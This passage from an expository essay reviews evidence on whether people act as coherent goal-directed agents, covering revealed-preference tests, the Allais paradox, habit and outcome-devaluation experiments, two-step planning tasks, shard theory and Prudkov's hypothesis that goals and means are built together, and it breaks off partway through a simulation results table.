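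But the second week's basket would have cost only 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 euros in the first week, and the first week's basket would also have cost 8 euros in the second. In the first week she could therefore have bought 4 packets and 2 bars and had 2 euros left, which suggests that she preferred the basket she chose. Her choice in the second week suggests the opposite. If more of either good is always better, no utility function for coffee and chocolate fits both choices. She could have bought 4 packets and 3 bars in the first week and 3 packets and 4 bars in the second, which would have given her 7 of each instead of 6 for the same 20 euros.

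The general rule is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If a shopper's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes one basket at least as much as another, she must never buy the second when the first costs less. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this rule exactly when some increasing utility function fits it. That function may depend only on the amounts bought, so the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't apply.

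Afriat also devised an index of how badly a set of choices breaks the rule. We shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size, and count a basket as turned down only if the smaller budget would have covered it. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The two weeks of shopping contradict each other as long as 10e is more than 8, so the index is 0.8. We can also measure the inconsistency in money. A trader who bought each basket in the week when it cost 8 euros and sold it to the shopper for 10 would make 4 euros in total.

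### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account by picking a position on a line. The slope of the line determined how many red points they gave up for each extra blue point. The computer then chose one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received the payout from one round, at one euro for every 4 points.

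The average index was 0.881, so one would have to shrink the budgets by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. About 45% of the real participants scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to a utility maximiser, and 23% never contradicted themselves.

People under 35 had an average score of 0.920, compared with 0.843 for those over 64, while differences by education were smaller. Among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, and controlling for past income and attitudes to risk made little difference. This is a correlation, but random mouse errors are unlikely to explain it.

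Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (*GARP for Kids*, 2001) asked children and undergraduates in Oregon to choose a bundle of crisps and fruit juice from each of 11 lists, and let each of them keep one of the bundles they chose. On average, the seven-year-olds made 4.3 choices that conflicted with another of their choices, the eleven-year-olds made 2.1 and the undergraduates made 2.0, compared with 8.9 for random choice.

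| Group | Choices | No contradictions | Average index | Index of random choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children of about 7 | 11 | 26% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Children of about 11 | 11 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Undergraduates | 11 | 65% | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Dutch adults | 25 | 23% | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The Dutch adults aren't necessarily less rational than the children, since making 25 choices from finely graded lines gave them many more chances to contradict themselves. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against reading their result as the share of children who can choose rationally. They had first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison. Most of these economists cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about getting the snacks they liked. They always took as much as possible of one good, and explained afterwards that they knew this would keep their choices consistent.

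So a perfect score doesn't show that a person has the goal the experimenter is looking for. A Dutch participant who put every point into the blue account, whatever the price, would also score 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to count, so putting more points into the more expensive one is a bad choice whether or not a person likes risk. To check for this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733.

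### The Allais choices

GARP tests whether a person has one consistent ranking, but not whether she ranks gambles by their expected utility, which also requires independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Both choices can be presented as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of euros.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
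|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel much the same and 5 million is more than 1 million. But A and B differ only on the last eleven tickets, and they differ there exactly as C and D do. If we write out the expected utilities and cancel what each pair has in common, choosing A implies

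0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and choosing D implies the reverse. No values of u satisfy both.

This pattern differs from the shopper's mistake because someone who always chooses A and D may have a complete and transitive ranking of all four gambles, such as A, B, D, C, and may stick to it for life. Her preferences are fixed, but they don't fit the expected utility formula. One could rescue the formula by counting "nothing, when I could have had a million for certain" as a worse outcome than plain nothing. That may match how people feel, but Ngo complained that this kind of fix is always available.

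### Mistakes or preferences?

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, made the Allais choices himself. On reflection he reversed one of them, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether other people see their violations this way. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, were shown six rules, including transitivity and independence, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

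Participants adopted the rules about 85% of the time. They adopted deliberately absurd opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", only about 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. Adopting a rule did not help them follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, and those who hadn't broke it in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw conflicts between their choices and the rules they had adopted, they changed their choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

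The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule that the Allais choices break. Participants changed their choices in 34% of these conflicts and left 47% unresolved. In a follow-up with 500 people online, the figures for independence and its absurd opposite were almost the same, with 31% of conflicts leading to changed choices in both cases. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two rules, transitivity and the rule that adding an unchosen option to a menu shouldn't change the choice. They confirmed the result for the menu rule with 451 new participants. For some of the other rules there were too few data to show much, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had recorded only seven or eight conflicts with the absurd versions.

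Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. They also cite experiments in which people kept making the Allais choices after reading Savage's argument against them. These people may not have followed the argument, or they may have understood it and still wanted the certain million. In the second case, expected utility may be the wrong standard, as *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out.

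### Does inconsistency show that a person isn't an agent?

Choi and colleagues argue that choices that no utility function fits "cannot be considered purposeful". The shopper is a counterexample. She had no stable rate of exchange between coffee and chocolate, but she wanted both, spent her whole budget on them and came home with both. Likewise, someone who finds coffee on nine mornings out of ten and goes to the wrong place on the tenth has contradicted herself, but wanting coffee still explains most of what she does. Neither woman qualifies as an agent if agents must maximise expected utility, but both can under the definitions based on prediction or on represented outcomes. Afriat's index measures consistency by degree, and most people score much closer to 1 than random choosers do.

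Some inconsistency may also come from gaps in a person's preferences. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law and doesn't want to judge either to be at least as good as the other. Her preferences then violate completeness. She need not be indifferent between the two careers. If she were, an extra thousand euros a year from the law firm would make her prefer law, but it may not.

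The standard worry is that other people could exploit her. For example, she might swap the law firm's offer of 61,000 euros for a place in an orchestra, and then swap that for the law firm at 60,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something she likes less than what she started with. Thornley replies that she can protect herself with a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the last swap. The shopper could have used the same policy. If she had no preference between a basket with more coffee and one with more chocolate, neither purchase was a mistake on its own. But she passed up 4 packets and 3 bars in the first week, so under this policy she would have refused 4 packets and 2 bars in the second.

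In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that an agent with such gaps will pass up sure gains unless it behaves like a utility maximiser. Their agent refuses any swap that looks worse by even one of its standards. Under this rule, if the musician held the 60,000 offer, she would refuse the place in the orchestra, even if she could then exchange it for the 61,000 offer. Thornley answered that they had considered only this one short-sighted rule. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid any strategy that is worse than another available to them. A commenter objected that Petersen's agent avoids losses only by, in effect, settling its preferences at the start.

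Even if the commenter is right, a person who settles such a question once may settle it differently the next time. We could write down a utility function for each occasion after the fact, but we couldn't use it to predict her next choice. Experiments rarely detect such gaps, because participants have to pick something. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their design can't identify even indifference.

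### Are more intelligent agents more coherent?

Even if people become more consistent between the ages of 7 and 11, still more intelligent agents may be further from maximising one function. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed this in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, arguing that having a single well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, and that it gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. To test this, he asked people to rank humans, animals, machine learning models and organisations by intelligence and, separately, by coherence. They tended to rank the more intelligent ones as less coherent.

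The survey recorded impressions, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* mentions that the respondents were the author's friends. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the questions about coherence mixed at least two ideas. An entity can look incoherent because it undermines its own efforts, or because it has many goals and observers can't see how they fit together. We know far more about people's projects and regrets than about ants', so we are bound to notice more conflicts in people. The ranking therefore shows that human inconsistency is obvious to other humans, but it is weak evidence about how consistently people choose.

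*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures incoherence in AI models instead of relying on impressions. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next, and calls a model more incoherent the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. Anthropic, the AI company that published the work, reports that failures become more incoherent as tasks get harder and the models reason for longer. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it is almost always right, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

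## Do people act for outcomes or out of habit?

A woman who goes to the kitchen every morning out of habit is perfectly consistent, so we can't infer from her consistency whether she goes there for the coffee. In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for a goal-directed action. The belief criterion requires an instrumental belief, and the desire criterion requires a desire for the outcome. A habit fails the desire criterion because the situation triggers it regardless of how much the person currently values the outcome.

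### How an outcome-devaluation experiment works

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then reduces the food's value to the rat in its home cage, either by letting it eat pellets until it is full or by making it sick after it has eaten some. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing produces no pellets, so it can't learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant. It has to combine what it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants them. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in the food's value should directly affect the pressing only if the rat uses both pieces of information.

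After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a spoiled food than for one they still want, but after much longer training they keep pressing for the spoiled food. Adams discovered this effect of overtraining, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) mentions a lengthy series of studies that replicated it. The usual explanation is that two systems compete for control. One uses knowledge of what pressing achieves. In the other, each reward strengthens a link between the surroundings and the response that contains no information about the food. But overtraining doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that had a choice of two responses during training stayed goal-directed however long they trained.

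In *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain* (2007), Valentin and colleagues adapted the test for 19 people in a brain scanner. The participants learned which actions brought them tomato juice, chocolate milk and orange juice. They then drank one of these until they wanted no more of it, and chose again without receiving any drinks. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), they chose the action for the unwanted drink less often, as expected after moderate training. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, also depended on whether they were choosing a drink they still wanted.

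### Does practice turn people's actions into habits?

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining can make people, like rats, keep working for food they no longer want. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. A snack became available every ten seconds on average, so pressing very fast gained little. Rats form habits more readily on schedules of this kind. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. In the test, the people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

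For several years this was the only experiment to have produced habits in people through practice. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

| What participants did | People | Amount of practice compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
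| Pressed a key to earn coins in a game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Pressed a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a white square on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless the participant pressed the left pedal, and a square on the right meant the same for the right wrist and pedal. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and extra practice made no significant difference. The noise experiment showed a hint of an effect of practice after 48 trials, but people who had done 96 adjusted as well as those who had done four.

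The last two experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but outside a scanner. If her effect was as large as it had looked, 16 people would have been enough to find it again. In each experiment, however, the results were about four times as likely if practice made no difference as if it did. People did keep pressing somewhat for the snack they had just filled up on. In the popcorn experiment, de Wit and colleagues then ran a faster test and told people to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other. So some of the earlier pressing may have come from uncertainty about what they were supposed to do.

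In *Determining the effects of training duration* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, repeated her experiment with 306 people in four laboratories and found no effect of practice in any of them. Only 94 people clearly adjusted to the change in the snack's value. The other 212 adjusted little or not at all, and they made up 68% of those with one day of training and 71% of those with three. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people have formed one by the end of the first day, so further practice has no effect. In an exploratory analysis of the 199 people who had completed questionnaires, practice seemed to produce habits in those with little anxiety and worry. This might explain Tricomi's result, since people who volunteer for scanner studies tend to be less anxious.

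Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of the 212 participants still wanted the snack. A person who feels full knows nobody will make her eat what she earns, and she may want it for later. She may also press because she is bored, or because she thinks the aim is a high score. In all these cases her pressing serves a goal, but not the one the experimenter had in mind.

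To rule out such goals, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth real money. After training, they told participants in a message that gold would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 students, 71 adjusted their behavior strongly, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. The share who adjusted strongly was 56% after one day of training and 77% after three, though one would expect it to be lower after more training if practice produced habits. The researchers found no evidence that anxious people behaved differently.

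They also reanalysed data from Pool and colleagues and from Gera and colleagues, who had later repeated the experiment in a scanner and again found no effect of practice. People whose liking for the snack had dropped less also changed their behaviour less, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28. Lingering appetite probably explains some of the pressing, but these correlations are too weak to show that it explains most of it. Telling people that gold now costs them money may also encourage them to think about what they are doing more than a full stomach does. There was no comparison group that ate snacks, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from this.

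De Wit and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of the test. It can't show whether a person who keeps pressing has a strong habit or is bad at using what she knows about outcomes. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, and psychologists have often put this down to excessive habits. But practice hardly affects the results in healthy people, so de Wit and colleagues think the patients' difficulty is more likely to lie in goal-directed control.

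Another way to look for habits is to break the link between the action and the outcome, which tests the belief criterion more directly. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that this method did no better after three days of training, and concludes that the test isn't sensitive enough. It also considers the possibility that the participants hadn't formed habits, since people vary a great deal in how much practice they need.

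Three days may well be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that everyday habits depend on familiar surroundings and on practice spread over weeks or months, whereas laboratory practice takes place in a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) found no effect of a fivefold increase in practice, but all of that practice took place in a single session. We therefore can't learn much from the failures about a woman who has made coffee in the same kitchen for ten years. They do show that after thousands of repetitions over a few days, people can usually still stop when they no longer want the outcome.

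### Habits when there is no time to think

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found clearer signs of habit by limiting the time people had to respond. Participants learned a response to each of four symbols, either in a single session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of them. When people had to respond very soon after seeing a symbol, those who had practised for four days gave the old response more often than those who had practised for one session. When they had longer to prepare, the amount of practice made no difference.

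*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) found something similar with two sets of learned behaviours. More practice biased people towards the familiar set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they responded after two and a half to three seconds. This is hard to explain as a general weakness in goal-directed control, because the same people did well when they had more time. Practice seems to make the old response available sooner while still allowing knowledge of the current situation to replace it if there is time. Similarly, a woman who has moved her cups to a new cupboard may reach for the old cupboard when she is in a hurry, although she knows where the cups are.

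In Hardwick's experiment, however, people still wanted to answer correctly and only the way to do it had changed, so it is evidence about the belief criterion more than the desire criterion. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Luque and colleagues that did change the value of the outcomes. Practice made people slower to respond correctly to a signal for something they no longer wanted, but again only under time pressure.

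### Planning in the two-step task

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action and repeats those that have been rewarded. A model-based learner learns which outcomes follow from which actions and uses this to work out the best action. When an outcome loses its value, only the model-based learner can adjust immediately, because a model-free score doesn't record which outcome it came from.

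In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task to separate acting for outcomes from acting out of habit. A participant first picks one of two symbols, which leads to one of two new pairs. She then picks a symbol from that pair and may win money. Each first symbol leads to one particular pair 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

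A simplified version with trams shows how the task works. Suppose that the red tram goes to the harbour 70% of the time and to the market otherwise, and that the blue tram does the reverse. The coffee drinker thinks that she has an even chance of finding coffee in either place. She takes the red tram, ends up at the market, and finds coffee there. If she is model-free, she raises her score for the red tram, say from 0.5 to 0.75, and takes it again. If she is model-based, she raises her estimate for the market to 0.75 and leaves the harbour at 0.5. The trams are then worth

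red: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575; blue: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675,

so she takes the blue one. Success after an unusual journey therefore makes a model-free learner stay and a model-based learner switch.

Daw and colleagues' participants seemed to do some of both. Researchers usually describe such behaviour with a weight, w. Each tram's overall value is w times its model-based value plus (1 − w) times its model-free value. The coffee drinker would switch to the blue tram if w was above about 0.71. On this reading, w measures how much a person plans rather than relying on something like habit.

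Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) challenged this reading. They simulated agents that always planned but had a mistaken model of the task, and found that the standard analysis could classify them as mixtures of model-based and model-free. For example, suppose the coffee drinker believed that passengers on the red tram got a voucher that cafés accept. Finding coffee would then be a reason to take the red tram again, wherever it had gone, so she would look partly model-free even though she was always planning. Feher da Silva and Hare then gave real participants better instructions. In one version, flying carpets usually went to a particular mountain, but the wind sometimes blew them to another. When a story explained the unusual journeys, people behaved in an almost wholly model-based way.

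If Feher da Silva and Hare are right, many of the earlier "mixed" results may have arisen because participants misunderstood the task. Two other findings fit this explanation. *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* (Wise, Emery and Radulescu, 2024) cites a comparison in which story-like instructions led to more model-based choices than abstract ones, and suggests that familiar objects and actions help people use what they know about the task's structure. De Wit and colleagues report that people with higher model-based scores on the two-step task adjusted better in devaluation tests, while model-free scores were unrelated to adjustment. If the model-free score measured habit, people with high scores should have adjusted worse.

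This doesn't mean that people always plan. Participants in the two-step task choose between unfamiliar symbols and have had little time to develop habits. They have also just been told how the task works, and people seldom get such explanations in ordinary life.

### Are values learned heuristics?

Some AI alignment researchers think human values are closer to learned, context-dependent heuristics than to a fixed goal that people plan for. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one such theory, called shard theory, in 2022. A shard is a piece of learned decision-making that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those where the rewards came. For example, a baby who sees a carton of juice, grabs it and enjoys the taste becomes more likely to grab juice in similar situations. Once she knows more about the world, the same shard can lead her to plan a trip to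 the fridge. An adult has many shards, and what she does depends on which are active and how strongly each favours the available plans.

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, offers a related account that he calls speculative and probably wrong in many details. He thinks basic rewards such as food train stored behaviours that needn't be consistent with one another. Once people have enough to eat and somewhere to live, these rewards give them little guidance about what to do next. People then rely on ideas absorbed mainly from their culture, such as what a good parent does, and plan by asking what would fit those ideas. The brain can also learn to find an action rewarding because it fits. Since experience keeps changing both the ideas and the rewards attached to them, Millidge sees no place in the brain where a fixed utility function could be stored without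 being altered.

Millidge argues that his account explains why people often don't know what they want, act against their professed values, and change those values after a conversation. A theory that people maximise one fixed utility function cannot easily explain all of these facts. But Millidge set out to explain them, so they support his account less than a successful prediction would.

The devaluation and two-step results fit the planning view better than the view that people only repeat what has worked. Someone who had only learned to press the left pedal would have kept pressing it after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes. But these results don't refute Pope and Turner or Millidge, because their theories also allow for planning. This makes the theories hard to test, since both planned and unplanned actions can be made to fit them.

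Heuristics explain errors under time pressure more easily than planning does. People's errors lean towards the response they have practised most, whereas we would expect a planner who ran out of time to spread her guesses over the possible responses. Cues can also influence what people do regardless of what they currently want. De Wit and colleagues describe experiments in which a picture that people associated with popcorn made them more likely to press the key for popcorn, even after popcorn had lost its value. Without such a picture, the same people took the loss of value into account.

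In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues cite, researchers gave people stale popcorn in either a cinema or a meeting room. In the cinema, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, but in the meeting room the habit made no such difference. People who just wanted tasty popcorn should have left it in both places. The result is consistent with the surroundings triggering the eating, although it relies on people's own reports of their habits.

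Even this experiment doesn't show what shard theory implies, that people's final goals vary with the situation. The cinema might have made people want popcorn, or it might have set off the movements of eating without making them want it. Researchers could find out by putting the popcorn somewhere unfamiliar, where the usual movements wouldn't reach it. If habitual eaters fetched it in the cinema but not in the meeting room, the cinema would have given them a goal that they could pursue by new means.

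## Does the mind build goals and means separately or together?

Someone who fetched popcorn from an unfamiliar place would be combining a goal with a new means. Most theories of planning assume that people can do this freely, because they treat having a goal and finding a means as separate steps. Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, argues instead that the mind builds a goal and a means together in one unconscious process.

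### Starting from the goal

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes it for granted that he will try to heal his patient and asks what would bring that about, then what would bring that about in turn, until he reaches something he can do straight away. The philosopher Butterfill divides the task similarly in *Lecture 09*. A person has to work out which outcomes she can achieve, which means she has of achieving each one, and which means best balances its drawbacks against how well it suits the purpose.

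In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a computer program that worked backwards from a goal in much this way. It used a method called means-ends analysis, in which it compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it couldn't perform the action yet, it made the missing condition a subgoal and started again.

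Suppose the coffee drinker is at home with no coffee or cash, and the café takes only cash. Means-ends analysis would go as follows.

| Step | Current goal | Action that would help | Can she do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have coffee | Buy a cup at the café | No, she has no cash |
| 2 | Have cash | Use the cash machine | No, she is at home |
| 3 | Be at the cash machine | Walk there | Yes |
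| 4 | Have cash | Use the cash machine | Yes |
| 5 | Be at the café | Walk there | Yes |
| 6 | Have coffee | Buy a cup at the café | Yes |

The goal in the last row is the same as in the first. If the cash machine were broken, she could look up another action that gets her coffee, such as borrowing some from a neighbour, without changing what she wants. Her knowledge of what cash machines do would also help her with quite different goals.

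The coffee drinker does have to remember what the cash is for. Theorists often supposed that the mind has a special "goal stack" for this, in which each subgoal sits on top of the goal it serves. Altmann and Trafton (2002) explained it with ordinary memory instead. In their model, leftover memories of old goals interfere with the current one, a new goal takes time to strengthen, and a suspended goal needs a cue to bring it back. They tested the model against people's times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. If they are right, the coffee drinker might stand at the cash machine and wonder why she came, but the goal she forgot would still be a separate item in memory from the trip to the machine.

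Goal-systems theory, which Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed in 2002, describes goals and means as separate but linked items in a network. One goal can have many means, and one means can serve many goals. Thinking of a goal tends to bring its means to mind. The more goals a means serves, the weaker its link to each of them, and the less useful it seems for any one. So if the coffee drinker also meets friends and does her accounts at the café, the café may come to mind less readily when all she wants is coffee.

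### The search problem

Finding a means can take a lot of searching. A plan with six steps and ten options at each step has a million possible versions, and someone who considered one a second would need more than eleven days to get through them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* makes the general point that planning from a model of the world takes a lot of computation. Prudkov goes further and claims that if people built goals independently of means, they could find a suitable means only by searching through all the possible ones. He also claims that nobody has solved this problem since AI researchers noticed it in the 1950s.

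This overstates the difficulty. If the coffee drinker realises she will need cash halfway through, she can plan three steps to the cash machine and three more to the café. She then has 10³ + 10³ = 2,000 partial plans to consider instead of a million. Habits may also help. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) discusses a goal-directed process that chooses among whole habitual sequences as well as single actions. If she had ten sequences of three steps each, she could cover all six steps with two choices and would have only 100 plans to consider. Such shortcuts can miss the best plan, but people often miss it too.

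Prudkov considers whether people search unconsciously and become aware of only the best few options. If so, he argues, they should do well in simple psychological experiments, where there are few options to search, yet they often do badly. But people can do badly on a simple problem for other reasons, such as misunderstanding it, as may have happened in the two-step task.

He also rejects the popular idea that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. He thinks that if it did, people would think in a qualitatively different way under time pressure, and he cites studies of reasoning in which they don't. But in Hardwick's experiment, practised responses took over only when people had very little time, which suggests that time pressure does make a qualitative difference to some behaviour.

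### Prudkov's joint construction hypothesis

Prudkov classifies goal-directed agents by whether their goals and means are innate or arbitrary, and by whether the agent acquires them jointly or separately. Here "innate" has the broad sense of fixed in advance, and "arbitrary" means that the agent can form new goals and means.

| | Jointly | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | Other animals, habits, most modern machine learning | Impossible, according to Prudkov |
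| Arbitrary | People, according to Prudkov | The usual view of human planning, early AI programs |

On this scheme, other animals are born with basic goals and matching means, and develop more with the help of innate signals such as pain and pleasure. He puts habits in the same cell because they ignore the present situation. He rules out innate goals with separate innate means because the two generally wouldn't fit each other, and the agent couldn't change either. But natural selection could make them fit. An animal might inherit hunger, thirst and the ability to walk, and use walking to satisfy both needs. The cell for people also needs support from outside the table, which shows only that joint construction of arbitrary goals and means is conceivable.

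To explain how joint construction works, Prudkov proposes a criterion of minimal construction costs, under which the mind forms whichever goal and means take the least effort to form. The criterion counts only the effort of putting the action together in the mind, so a person could still end up with a plan that is exhausting to carry out. Prudkov argues that people make mistakes even on simple problems because they use wrong information when it takes less effort to use.

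He expresses the criterion for an agent whose neural network can change its own structure. With the time index left out, a new goal-directed process should satisfy

min Λ(ρ(Ω)) + min Ξ(Ω), given that ζ(Ω) > T,

where both minima are over Ω, the structure of the network. Here ρ is a measure on the elements of the network, Λ describes the interactions among them, Ξ describes changes to the structure, ζ is how coherently the elements work together, and T is a threshold. In words, the network should interact and change as little as it can while becoming coherent enough to act. The goal and the means are then both spread over the changed network.

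Prudkov compares this to the principle of least action in physics. Physicists can predict an object's path because they can calculate the action of each possible path, but nobody can yet calculate how much effort a thought takes to construct. Prudkov acknowledges that defining the terms of his formula is "not a trivial problem". Until someone defines them, we can claim that any plan took the least effort to construct, much as we can claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The formula also has no term for whether the means would achieve the goal, so coherence must somehow ensure that they match.

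His example is a hungry woman who thinks of some grocery shops. Their prices, the routes to them and her feelings about them come to mind together, without any conscious search. The cheapest shop may not occur to her. If only one shop comes to mind, she may go there. As she leaves home, a new construction makes her notice the things that will help her reach it. If several shops come to mind, she can deliberately compare them, but within a picture of the situation that the unconscious process has already supplied.

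This plausibly describes what it is like to think of a shop, but goal-systems theory fits it just as well. The woman was hungry before she thought of any shop, and her wish for food could have brought to mind the means she associates with it. The example would support joint construction only if it showed that she had no such goal until the shops came to mind.

Prudkov's other main example is getting to the 35th floor of a skyscraper. People normally take the lift, but they could use the stairs if there is no electricity, or climb the outside wall with suitable equipment if the stairs have also collapsed. Prudkov argues that each of these requires its own psychological arrangement, with its own goals and means, although we would usually call them three means to one goal. Anyone can take the lift without much thought, but people climb 35 flights of stairs only if they have a serious need to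 get there, and climbing the wall would demand extreme concentration and will.

He concludes that the separate construction of goals and means is "correct at the level of social practice but a psychological illusion" for a particular action. He thinks the illusion arises because people can't easily act and observe themselves acting at the same time. They remember the main goal and whether they reached it, but forget most of the adjustments they made to goals and means on the way.

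The example does show that subgoals depend on the means. A climber has to look for handholds, and a passenger in a lift doesn't. But suppose a woman is walking up to the 35th floor for a meeting. If the lift starts working again, she will probably take it, and if someone cancels the meeting, she will turn round. The simplest explanation is that she has kept the same goal. Prudkov allows that the lower levels of an action can change while the upper levels stay the same. If so, a person can keep an upper-level goal while replacing the means to it, which is most of what the separate view requires.

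What counts as the goal also depends on how abstractly we describe the action. In *Preferred Levels of Agency*, Dubourg, Chevallier and Chambon point out that people can represent the same action concretely or abstractly, and propose that individuals have stable preferences between the two. One person on the stairs might say she is climbing to the next landing, and another that she is going to a meeting. We couldn't tell from these answers whether each person had built her goal and means separately or together.

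Prudkov anticipates the objection that people often have a goal but no idea how to reach it. For example, he would like to be a winged dragon roaming between the stars, but doesn't know how to become one. He replies that nobody could dream of this without first selecting information about dragons from everything else, and that a person who thinks there is no method has still chosen one, though an inappropriate one. But thinking about dragons isn't a method of becoming a dragon. If having a goal in mind counts as having a means, then every goal comes with a means by definition, and no observation could show otherwise.

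He also cites evidence that the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in goal-directed behaviour, doesn't process goals and means separately. We would expect this if people built goals and means together, but it could also happen if they formed a goal first and then used the same brain region to find a means to it.

### The simulation and the instruction experiment

*On the construction of artificial general intelligence* was published as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article, and its only new evidence is a computer simulation. A simple organism moves around a field containing 200 objects, 50 in each of four colours. Its neural network makes it approach some colours and avoid others, and any object it touches disappears. It usually sees five or six objects at once, which pull it in different directions, so it gets trapped moving back and forth in a small area. Prudkov compares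 it to Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two piles of hay.

He ran the organism 50 times in each of four modes, for 15 minutes at a time.

| Mode | What can change in the network | Average number of objects cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 18.24 |
| 2 | Strengths of connections, when the organism touches a red or green object | 10.02 |
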